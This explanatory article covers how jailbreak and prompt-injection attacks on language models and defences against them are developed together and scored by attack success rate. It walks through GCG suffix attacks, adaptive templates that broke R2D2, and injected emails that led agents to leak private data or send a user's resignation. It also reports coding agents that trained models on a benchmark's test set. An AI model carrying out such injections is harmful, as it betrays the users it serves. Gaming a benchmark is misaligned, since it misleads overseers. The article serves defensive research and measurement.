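# How attack and defence research on language models shapes, and wears out, the scores that measure it

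## Attacks, defences and how their success is scored

Companies that build large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with malware or chemical weapons. Users can sometimes get around these refusals by rewording a request or surrounding it with misleading context, and many researchers now work on finding and fixing such failures. Those who attack models and those who defend them mostly report their progress with the same number, the attack success rate (ASR), which is roughly the percentage of attacks that work. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on the subject in *What Counts as Attack Success?* and found that 66 reported it. People read a falling ASR as a sign of a safer model and a rising one as a sign of a better attack, but how far either reading is justified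 depends on how the rate was measured.

### Red teaming

Attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses is called red teaming. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as a structured effort to test an AI system for flaws, often with adversarial methods. But *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a field without consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of red teaming, and repeats the concern that some of it is done more for show than to reduce risk.

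In manual red teaming, people write the attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) observed in *The Attacker Moves Second* that expert humans routinely outperform existing automated methods. But people are slow, and Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) argued in *HarmBench*, the paper behind the benchmark of that name, that manual testing cannot cover the range of situations a model will encounter. Another reason to automate, given in *PersonaTeaming* (2025), is to spare testers long exposure to harmful material.

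In automated red teaming, a program produces the attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe one arrangement in which an attacker model writes an input, the target model responds, and a judge model decides whether the response is harmful. The verdict is used as the reward to train the attacker model, and the loop repeats without human intervention. Other methods search through possible inputs by trial and error, or use the target model's internal calculations to work out which change of wording would help most. In each case a score guides the search, so scoring shapes the attack before anyone reports a result.

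### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get round the limits the developer has set on what the model may produce.

In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants text in something the model will read on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email. LLMs take in instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence inside an email can work as an instruction. The user is often the victim. For example, an assistant with access to the user's inbox might read a malicious message and then forward private mail to a stranger. The risk has grown with agents, which are LLMs that can use tools and take actions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of several AI companies and of the US and British government AI institutes, note that companies increasingly deploy agents in high-stakes settings where they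 process emails, documents and code from outside.

The names cause some confusion. Vassilev and colleagues call the third-party attack "indirect" prompt injection, and reserve "direct" prompt injection for a user who tries to override the application's own instructions. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Under the test that Nasr and colleagues use, which is easier to apply, a jailbreak works against the intent of the model's designer, and a prompt injection against the intent of its user. The distinction also matters for scoring, because anyone with the logs can check whether a prompt injection made an agent forward an email, but deciding whether a jailbroken model's paragraph about explosives is harmful takes judgement.

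### Defences and the attacker's access

Mazeika and colleagues sort defences into those that work on the model itself and those that operate around it. Safety training is further training, usually on human or AI feedback, that makes the model refuse harmful requests. In adversarial training, developers also generate attacks and train the model to refuse them. Filters are separate programs, often smaller models, that scan the model's inputs or outputs and block what looks harmful. A system prompt is a standing set of instructions that the developer places before the user's text, which can include what to refuse.

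Developers usually combine several of these, partly because each has weaknesses. Filters, for example, can also be attacked, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that they may fail on the same inputs as the model they guard. The term "target model" therefore covers the language model and any defences around it, so adding or removing a filter changes what is being tested.

Attackers also differ in how much they can see. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

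- With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can observe its internal states and calculate how a change of input would affect the output.
- With black-box access that includes scores, the attacker can only send inputs, but receives the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words along with its response.
- With plain black-box access, the attacker sees the final text and nothing else, like an ordinary user.

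The levels are less separate than they look. Anyone has white-box access to an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, and inputs that work on such a model sometimes work on a closed one too. Researchers call this a transfer attack. Effort varies as much as access does. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, built a public leaderboard that lists both, and among the attacks on one small Meta model behind one filter, the average number of queries ran from 25 to 12.8 million. (The cheapest attack had a head start, since it reused material from earlier successes.)

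### The attack success rate

Mazeika and colleagues define the attack success rate for one behaviour, one attack method and one target model. A behaviour is a short description of one harmful thing that testers try to make the model do, such as writing a phishing email. A test case is an actual input that the attack method produces for that purpose. The definition is:

ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) Σ c(f_T(x_i), y)

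- y is the behaviour.
- g is the attack method.
- f is the target model.
- N is the number of test cases that g produces for y, and x_i is any one of them. The sign Σ means that the terms for all N test cases are added up.
- f_T(x_i) is the target model's response to x_i, up to a length of T tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word.
- c is the judge, which gives 1 if the response counts as an instance of y and 0 if it does not.

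Suppose that the behaviour is writing a phishing email and that the attack method produces ten test cases. The target model refuses five of them and writes the email for two. For one, it opens with a refusal but then writes the email. The last two responses contain neither a refusal nor a phishing email, since one is an obvious parody and the other is off topic. A judge that checks for the behaviour gives a 1 to three of the ten responses and a 0 to the rest. The scores sum to 3, so the ASR is 3/10, or 30%.

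The same ten test cases can produce other numbers:

| How the testers score | What counts as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judge looks for the behaviour | The two emails, and the one that follows a refusal | 3/10 = 30% |
| Same judge, but responses stop after a few dozen words | The two emails | 2/10 = 20% |
| Judge looks only for the absence of a refusal phrase | The two emails, the parody and the stray response | 4/10 = 40% |
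| Share of behaviours with at least one success | The one behaviour | 1/1 = 100% |

The last row departs from HarmBench's formula but is common. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) call the name "attack success rate" misleading, because the figure reflects the share of goals the attacker met rather than the share of attacks that worked, and because papers differ in what they count as meeting a goal.

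The right choice among the four numbers depends on what somebody wants to know. Measurement theorists use the word validity for how well a measurement captures what people take it to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate a failure of validity with an absurd case, in which a researcher defines an undesirable response as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". The definition is precise and easy to apply, but the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety.

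### Four choices behind the number

Every attack success rate (ASR) depends on four choices: the behaviours, the attacks, the conditions under which the model responds (including how many attempts the attacker gets), and the judge.

The behaviours come first because they define what counts as "harmful". HarmBench has 510 of them, from cybercrime to copyright violation. Its attack success rates were considerably higher for requests that came with a supporting document than for requests to reproduce copyrighted text, which were also judged more strictly. Some lists include requests that are barely harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined 160 requests from a large jailbreak study by Chu and colleagues, in which models had complied with between 31% and 52% of the requests without any attack. Several requests under "adult content" were ordinary questions, such as how paid subscriptions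 to adult websites work. Only one of the ten under "political activities" clearly broke the policy that the list was meant to reflect. A high success rate on such a list is therefore partly due to models answering questions they were allowed to answer.

The main choice in attacks is between static and adaptive testing. A static attack set is a fixed list of inputs written without knowledge of the defence under test, while an adaptive attack is designed or tuned against that particular defence. Static sets take little effort to run and rerun, but a good result on one shows only that the defence stops those inputs. Chao and colleagues similarly note that the success rate of attacks carried over from an undefended model is a lower bound on what the strongest attacker could reach. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested two of Anthropic's models on 7,826 harmful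 requests with four families of automated attack. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted over repeated tries. Results also depend on the route of the attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a low failure rate when injections arrived directly in the chat and a higher one when they came through tools and outside content.

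The conditions can change the score substantially. Mazeika and colleagues found that the permitted length of the response alone could change the ASR by up to 30% under the judges that earlier papers had used, which searched for set phrases. Those papers had not used a standard length. In HarmBench, the model always picks the most probable next token, so the same input gives the same response. Ordinary chatbots usually add some randomness, so an attacker can get a different response by asking again. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1% and 392 attempts, that comes to 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model, 50 times each, with no jailbreak and with the randomness turned up. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests.

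Success rates also rise with repeated attempts against newer models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong prompt injections got through 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%, so some cases were probably much harder to break than others.

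For the later Opus 4.6, the technology news site VentureBeat reported several success rates from Anthropic's safety document. The attack never worked in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Against a version that operated a graphical interface, it worked 17.8% of the time on the first attempt without extra safeguards, and by the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6% without them and 57.1% with them. In a mid-2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published prompt-injection rates for several numbers of attempts, OpenAI published a single score, and Google published none.

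The score also depends on the judge, which may be a person, a simple rule or another model. Wan and colleagues applied eight automated judges to identical responses from two models under one attack and got success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. A human annotator's labels gave rates of 4.2% and 5.0% for the two models. Changing only the cutoff for a judge that grades from 1 to 5 moved the rate from 4.6%, when grades of 3 and above counted as success, to 1.3%, when only the top grade did. Some of this spread is error by the judges, but some of it reflects different definitions of success. HarmBench counts any clear attempt at the behaviour, even code that would not run, because its designers wanted to separate a model's willingness from its skill. Wan and colleagues' annotator counted fake news only if it could plausibly do harm.

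Developers and attackers can tune their work to each of these choices, even without intending to cheat. A developer can train a model on the behaviours in a popular benchmark or on the attacks that everybody runs. An attacker can allow more attempts, and either can keep the judge that gives the better-looking result. Mazeika and colleagues found several earlier papers that measured success with the same metric their attack had optimised. They warned that when researchers develop attacks and defences together, the metrics "can face considerable optimization pressure" from both sides.

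## How attacks and defences are developed against each other

In codevelopment, researchers improve attacks and defences in turn, each against the latest version of the other. The researchers on both sides often work in the same company, and they measure success in the same way. Mazeika and colleagues wrote that red-teaming research benefits from codevelopment, and they designed HarmBench partly to support it. In a one-off audit, by contrast, testers attack a finished system and report what they found, and nobody has to repair the system or attack it again. Ordinary adversarial training changes the model but not necessarily the attacks. Jain and colleagues, for example, trained a model on a fixed set of harmful prompts in 2023, with poor results. Criminals and software vendors also respond to each other, but criminals don't publish their methods or report a success rate.

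A round of attack and defence takes months or years between published papers, and weeks or months inside a company that regularly releases new models. Within a single training run, there can be hundreds of rounds.

### Between papers: the rise and fall of R2D2

One full turn of the slow loop began with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG needs white-box access. It adds a string of tokens, usually meaningless to a human reader, to the end of a harmful request, and chooses those tokens to make one particular reply likely. That reply, the target string, is normally the opening of a compliant answer. The attack minimises this loss:

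L_GCG = −log f_θ(t | x)

- x is the test case, meaning the request plus the added tokens.
- t is the target string.
- f_θ(t | x) is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, begins its response to x with t.

The loss is 6.9 if the model gives the target string a probability of 0.1%, 0.69 at 50% and zero at 100%. At each step, GCG estimates which replacement tokens would reduce the loss, tries a number of them and keeps the best. The loss covers only the start of the response, so the attack relies on the model to keep complying once it has started.

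Mazeika and colleagues built a defence against this attack and called it Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). Their idea was to train a model on GCG test cases that keep changing as the model changes. The obstacle was cost, since GCG took about 20 minutes on one A100, a data-centre GPU, to produce a single test case against a model with 7 billion parameters. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 test cases, each with its own target string, and improves them a little at a time. Each round of training goes as follows:

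1. Draw eight test cases at random from the pool.
2. Run five steps of GCG on each, against the model as it now stands, and keep the improved versions.
3. Compute the "away" loss, −log(1 − f_θ(t | x)). This is high when the model is likely to produce the target string, so reducing it undoes GCG's work.
4. Compute the "toward" loss, −log f_θ(t_refusal | x), where t_refusal is a fixed refusal. Reducing it makes the refusal more likely.
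5. Compute an ordinary fine-tuning loss on a set of everyday conversations, so that the model stays useful.
6. Add the three losses together and adjust the model's parameters to reduce the sum.

With the away loss alone, the model could produce anything except the target string, so the toward loss gives it a response to produce instead. Every 50 rounds, the program resets 20% of the pool (36 test cases) to keep the attacks varied. The full 500 rounds took 16 hours on a machine with eight GPUs. Generating eight test cases from scratch each round, at 20 minutes each, would have taken about a week on the same machine.

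GCG succeeded against the resulting model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat. The cost in general ability looked modest. On MT-Bench, a test of knowledge and conversation scored out of ten, the model got 6.0, while Mistral 7B Instruct, which has the same base model, got 6.5. (The two also differ in the rest of their fine-tuning, so R2D2 may not account for the whole gap.)

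R2D2's gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG. In PAIR and TAP, for example, a second language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary language until one version works. Against R2D2, PAIR still succeeded 48% of the time and TAP 61%. Averaged over all the attacks in the comparison, R2D2 came third, behind the two Llama models that it had clearly beaten on GCG. Mazeika and colleagues suggested that defenders might need to train against several kinds of attack.

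R2D2 was only half of a codevelopment loop, because its test cases adapted to the model but the algorithm that produced them stayed the same. Within months, *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) supplied the other half by adapting the attack method to R2D2. The paper observed that R2D2 had learned to refuse inputs of one shape, a request followed by a string of tokens. The paper's usual prompt template has that shape, and it succeeded only 8% of the time, or 12% with extra optimisation. A template containing an example of the unwanted behaviour for the model to imitate succeeded 90% of the time. Adding random search, which changes a few tokens at a time and keeps any change that makes a compliant opening more likely, raised the rate to 100%.

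The best earlier result against R2D2 was TAP's 61%, but it is not directly comparable with the result from Andriushchenko and colleagues. They used 50 requests from an older list, AdvBench, and counted a success only when GPT-4 gave the response 10 out of 10. TAP's figure comes from HarmBench, which has its own behaviours and judge. The jump from 8% to 90% is better evidence because both figures come from the same test and judge. The new template was less effective on other models such as Llama 2, so the attackers had found a weakness particular to R2D2.

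Andriushchenko and colleagues concluded that testing with even a large suite of existing attacks can greatly overestimate robustness. HarmBench ran GCG afresh against R2D2 rather than simply replaying old inputs, but its list of methods was fixed, and nobody had considered what weaknesses R2D2 in particular might have.

Researchers have to test later defences against the attacks that defeated earlier ones. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports tests with GCG on 398 HarmBench behaviours and with the attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues on 40. The second test is harder because it optimises directly against each defended model, while the GCG inputs are transfer attacks. Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) showed in *AUTORISE* that coding agents can rewrite attack programs and keep the edits that raise the score, so new attacks may also arrive faster than before.

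### Within a release cycle

A company that releases models regularly can develop attacks and defences in-house, using the attacks that worked on one version to train the next. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind did this with its Gemini models. In the tests, a malicious email or calendar entry is designed to make the model pass on private data from the conversation, such as a passport number. Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, at least one of three automated attacks worked on more than 70% of test conversations in every setting. A highly successful attack cost less than $10 to develop.

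To prepare Gemini 2.5, the team generated a large variety of conversations in which the model uses tools, and used the three attacks to find injections that worked. A fourth program turned these into thousands of variations. To get good responses for the model to learn from, ones that ignore the injection and do what the user asked, the team ran the model with an added warning about private data and discarded any response that still obeyed the attacker. They then fine-tuned the model on the remaining responses and continued adversarial training with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and rewards make the successful ones more likely.

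How much this helped depends on which attacks do the measuring. On 1,799 prompts with injections developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. The team then let the three attacks adapt to Gemini 2.5:

| Attack | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (rewrites in ordinary language) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
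| Actor-Critic (rewrites in ordinary language) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search (adds random tokens) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The attacks' average success rate fell from 89% to 42%, a real improvement but a much smaller one than results on the old injections had suggested. Beam Search almost stopped working. TAP remained almost as effective in the calendar setting, which the team had deliberately kept out of the training data. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability limited the gains against attacks in ordinary language, since models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack. They wrote that without the adaptive tests they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

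These figures are for the model alone. When the team also placed a warning after the untrusted text, TAP's calendar rate fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. But a blanket warning against revealing private data has a drawback, because users sometimes want an assistant to share their details with someone they trust.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a cycle of attack and defence that can repeat between major releases. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack this agent. The attacker proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and retry several times before committing to a final version. In one case, it planted an email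 that led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive, when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply.

When the attacker finds a new class of attack that works, OpenAI trains an updated agent on it, giving priority to the attacks that currently succeed. The company can also use the records to improve its monitoring and the agent's standing instructions. One such round led to a new version of the agent, which OpenAI sent to all Atlas users. The internal attacker can see the agent's private reasoning, which criminals cannot, and OpenAI hopes this will let it find attacks first. It can also imitate techniques it sees outside attackers using. The announcement gives no success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much the update helped.

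The scale of this work has grown quickly. The whole R2D2 training run took 128 A100 GPU-hours. Before releasing GPT-5.6 in 2026, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 A100 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests. It planned to continue automated red teaming after release.

### Within one training run

In R2D2, the test cases changed during training, but the GCG algorithm that updated them stayed fixed. In self-play training, the attacker is also a language model, and both models learn from the same exchanges.

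*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses one model as both attacker and defender. As attacker, the model rewrites harmful requests to look more innocent and harmless ones to look more suspicious. As defender, it answers the rewritten requests without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A judge model then decides whether the rewritten request was harmful, and whether the response was harmful or a refusal.

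The defender gains or loses one amount according to whether its response was harmless, and another according to whether it was right to refuse or answer. The attacker gets the opposite. If both amounts are set to 1, the main rewards are:

| Rewritten request | Response | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer, no refusal | 0 | 0 |
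| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

If every request were harmful, the defender could score perfectly by refusing everything, so it loses two points for refusing a harmless one. The attacker also earns a bonus for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless, and both roles earn a bonus for giving their reasoning in the required format.

Liu and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simplified version of this game, with a single score that the defender tries to raise and the attacker tries to lower. If a refusal always scores exactly zero and the two sides reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy alone, then the defender's response to every possible prompt scores at least zero, which counts as safe. The defender can guarantee itself zero by refusing everything, so its equilibrium score must be at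 least zero. If any prompt led to a score below zero, the attacker would switch to that prompt. The theorem does not guarantee that a real model is safe, because training may never reach an equilibrium, the actual rewards contain extra terms, and "safe" means only that the judge scores the response as safe.

Self-play reduced harmful answers, but many attacks still succeeded. On a set of adversarial requests called WildJailbreak, a 14-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 74.2% of the time before training. Training it only as a defender, on a fixed set of attacks, reduced this to 50.5%, while self-play reduced it to 37.2%. X-Teaming, an attack planned over several turns of conversation, succeeded 76% of the time before self-play and 66% after.

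Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained the attacker and defender as separate models instead, updating one while the other stayed fixed and switching every few steps. A judge gives a score, A, from 0 to 1 for how fully the defender's response meets the harmful request. The attacker's reward is higher when A is higher and when its prompts are coherent and stick to the assigned goal. The defender receives 1 − A on harmful requests and a separate reward for helpfulness on harmless ones.

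When both models started untrained, the defender tended to dominate, because it is easier to deflect weak attacks than to discover good ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore gave the attacker a head start. Their defender failed on 31.7% of the WildJailbreak requests after training against an attacker with 7 billion parameters, and on 21.2% after training against one with 14 billion. The defender from AdvGame, an earlier two-model method by Paulus and colleagues, failed on only 8.5%, but it answered just 81.2% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, compared with 93.6% for the defender trained against the larger attacker.

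The attacker in this experiment also settled on a narrow set of approaches, and the team's remedies did not solve the problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this may be why their defender remained weak against some unfamiliar jailbreaks. Liu and colleagues got more varied attacks from self-play, where no tactic exceeded 30%. When they trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic. The two teams used different training methods, so it is hard to tell which difference kept the attacks varied.

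*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained with about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI then trained it against many defenders with different strengths, which encouraged it to look for each one's particular weaknesses.

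In each round, the program picks a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker and one place where the attacker may insert text, such as a search result. The attacker can try out drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. An attack that breaks the rules earns nothing. In the prompt-injection tasks, an attacker that follows the rules earns a reward if the defender carries out the malicious goal, and the defender earns one for ignoring that goal and completing the user's task. In a smaller experiment, the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist its current strategy, and recovered when the attacker found another.

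GPT-Red makes the fastest loop part of OpenAI's release cycle. OpenAI trained GPT-Red starting from GPT-5.5 and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. It had already used earlier versions of the attacker in training every production model since GPT-5.2. Expert humans had usually outperformed automated attacks, but GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in more scenarios than human red-teamers had in the 2025 competition that Dziemian and colleagues organised. Wallace and colleagues say that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not produce.

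When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the scenarios from that competition, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. None of the original human-written attacks worked, but they targeted older models. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the time on attacks and tasks that the team had deliberately held back from training, such as the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks. Scoring errors account for some of those failures. GPT-Red also supplied attacks for training, so its low success rate is weaker evidence of how well GPT-5.6 would resist attackers who work differently.

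### Why researchers do it

The main argument for developing attacks and defences together is that little is known about how well a defence works until somebody has seriously tried to break it. R2D2 looked strong until attackers changed the form of the input, and Gemini 2.5 looked much safer against old prompt injections than against new ones. Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern when they re-tested twelve published defences.

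Developers also learn from attacks what to repair. OpenAI calls finding attacks "a necessary prerequisite" for robust defences, and some experimental evidence supports training defenders against an attacker that keeps learning. Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed language model, the same model allowed to test and revise its attacks, and one that learned through self-play. Training against the self-play attacker produced the most robust defenders, and did so fastest.

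Developers do not expect this process to end. Shi and colleagues note that nobody can list every possible attack, so training on known ones cannot show that a model is robust. OpenAI thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. A defender mostly learns from the attacks its attacker tries, and GPT-Red has so far had less practice with images, long conversations and jailbreaks than with other prompt injections.

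## Why improving against a shared score can weaken it

The danger that Mazeika and colleagues pointed to follows from three premises:

1. Researchers, and the programs they run, keep the attacks and defences that score well and drop the others.
2. The score differs from what people take it to stand for, such as how hard a model is to misuse.
3. Attacks and defences can exploit some of that difference.

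If all three conditions hold, anyone who selects by the score also selects for whatever makes it wrong, and the gap between the score and what it is meant to measure grows.

The first premise clearly holds where a program does the selecting. In *AgenticRed*, Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write successive generations of red-teaming programs. In each generation, their system tried several candidates on a small set of HarmBench behaviours and kept only the one with the highest ASR to influence the next. People select less strictly by ASR. Developers reject a defence that makes a model useless, however low its ASR, and reviewers may value an attack for being new or needing few resources. But a team that has tried ten versions of an attack will normally publish the one with the highest ASR.

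Few people would dispute the second premise. The behaviours on a list are only a sample of the harm users might attempt, and judges make mistakes. The HarmBench judge that Yuan and colleagues used counted as successes a quarter of the responses that most human raters had called failures.

How much damage selection does depends on the third premise. If a judge gave the wrong verdict on a random 5% of responses, an attacker could get lucky but would have nothing to learn from the errors. If the judge instead reliably mistakes one style of harmless answer for a harmful one, an attack that produces this style will score well every time. A search that keeps whatever scores well can settle on that style without anyone knowing why it scores well.

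Even then, the selected methods may be good ones. Yuan and colleagues' winning program reached an ASR of 96% against Llama 2 7B on HarmBench, while the best earlier method in their comparison reached 60%. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark with its own requests and a judge that grades responses from 0 to 1, the program averaged 0.58 and the best earlier method averaged 0.12. So the program had become a much better attacker by a measure that nobody had used to select it, although 0.58 is less alarming than 96%. A method's true quality and the error in its score can rise together, at rates that depend on where the error comes from.

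### How a measure comes apart from its goal

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable when people make it a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four forms of this effect: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four can occur in red teaming.

Regressional Goodhart needs nothing but noise. If a score is the true quality plus a random error, a method with a very high score probably has both high quality and good luck. Suppose that the true success rates of many attacks follow a normal distribution around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the test adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 5. The true rate to expect behind a given score is then:

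expected true rate = 50 + [10² / (10² + 5²)] × (score − 50) = 50 + 0.8 × (score − 50)

An attack that scores 60% has an expected true rate of 58%, and one that scores 70% has an expected true rate of 66%. The gap between score and expected true rate doubles from 2 points to 4, but the attack with the higher score still has the higher expected true rate. This result depends on the errors being normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that if extreme errors are common enough, relative to extreme quality, the score and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. A judge that is usually about right but scores one odd style of response far too high would produce errors of this sort, and attacks that use the style would fill the top of the leaderboard.

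In extremal Goodhart, the score tracks the goal over the ordinary range and fails outside it. Testers might find that a judge agrees with people on plain refusals and plain compliance, but heavily optimised attacks can produce responses that are neither. When Mazeika and colleagues tested earlier judges on unusual responses, such as random harmless paragraphs or answers to a different harmful request, many did badly. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents, compares extremal Goodhart to extrapolation and notes that it is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the score can suddenly stop tracking the goal.

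Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a feature that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. For example, responses without an apology are usually more compliant. If an attacker gets the model to stop apologising, a judge that searches for apologies will report more successes, even if the answers are as useless as before. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar case in ordinary training. A model that learns to score answers may come to favour long ones, because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting on its score then produces longer answers that are no better.

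Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own goals. A bank might choose among chatbots by their ASR on HarmBench, and a vendor who knows this might train its model on the HarmBench behaviours. Manheim and Garrabrant call the version with incentives a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect the bounty on them. The second party can also be a model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this mechanism aside in 2022 because its models were not capable enough to manipulate their own scores, but coding agents now are. In PostTrainBench, agents must improve a small model's score on a benchmark, and *BAITBENCH* (2026) recounts that some of them trained the model on the benchmark's test set.

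### The luck of the best attack

The effect of noise is easy to calculate. Suppose that an attack has a true success rate p of 50% and that testers try it on n = 100 behaviours, with independent results. The standard error of the measured rate is:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or 5 points

Suppose a team develops 20 attacks that are all exactly this good and reports the one with the highest score. On average, the highest of 20 independent normal values lies about 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the winning attack will score about 50 + 1.87 × 5 = 59%. On a fresh set of behaviours, its expected score is still 50%. A team that picks the best of 20 equally good defences will report about 41%, because a lower score is better for a defence.

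| Equally good attacks tried | Best score, 100 behaviours | Best score, 410 behaviours | Best score, 50,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 55.8% | 52.9% | 50.3% |
| 20 | 59.3% | 54.6% | 50.4% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 56.2% | 50.6% |

HarmBench's test set has 410 behaviours. Adding behaviours reduces the error a great deal, while trying more attacks increases it slowly. Going from 20 attacks to 100 adds only three points, even on the smallest list of behaviours. Readers can correct for luck if they know how many attacks a team tried, but not if the paper mentions only the most successful one.

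These figures overstate the problem because they assume that the attacks' errors are independent, when in practice the attacks are all tested on the same behaviours. If the list contains many easy ones, all 20 scores rise together, which gives no attack an advantage. In the extreme case, all 20 attacks succeed on the same behaviours and get the same score, so picking the best doesn't inflate the score at all. If the errors of any two attacks have a correlation of ρ, the winner's expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

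Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured how alike 66 image classifiers were. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on the same photo 85% of the time, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. This is a correlation of roughly 0.6. Twenty attacks as similar as those classifiers would make a true 50% look like about 56%, rather than the 59% expected from independent attacks. Attacks from one family, such as the many variants of GCG, may well be that similar, but GCG and an attack that rewrites requests in ordinary language probably are not.

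Any error shared by all the attacks remains in their scores. An easy list of test prompts makes every attack look stronger than it is, so a leaderboard can rank the attacks correctly even though all its percentages are too high.

### Asking the same test again and again

Picking the best of 20 finished attacks is a mild form of test-set reuse. More often, a researcher runs an attack on the test behaviours, looks at the result, changes something and runs it again. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that a test set gives a fair estimate because the method under test does not depend on it. Once a researcher changes an attack in response to its score, the new version depends on the test set, and the usual guarantee of a fair estimate no longer applies.

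The difference between the two situations is large. Suppose that somebody asks k questions of a test set with n items, where each question is "how well does this method score?" If they choose all k methods in advance, the chance that any one score is off by more than ε falls roughly as e^(−2nε²). The chance that at least one of the k scores is that far off is at most k times as large. To keep this total chance constant, ε has to grow only as:

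√(log k / n)

If each method can depend on the earlier scores, Mania and colleagues note that a simple strategy can push the error as high as the order of:

√(k / n)

Going from 10 questions to 1,000 multiplies the first expression by 1.7 and the second by 10.

A quiz shows how the larger error arises. Suppose it has n = 100 yes-or-no questions, and someone who knows none of the answers hands in k = 100 random answer sheets and learns only the score of each. By luck, a sheet that scores above 50 agrees slightly with the answer key, and a sheet that scores below 50 disagrees slightly. The person reverses every answer on the low-scoring sheets, then takes the majority answer to each question across all 100 sheets. The small agreements add up in proportion to k/√n, while the randomness grows only as √k, so the advantage grows as their ratio, √(k/n). The combined sheet gets about 79% of the answers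 right, although the same person would do no better than chance on new questions.

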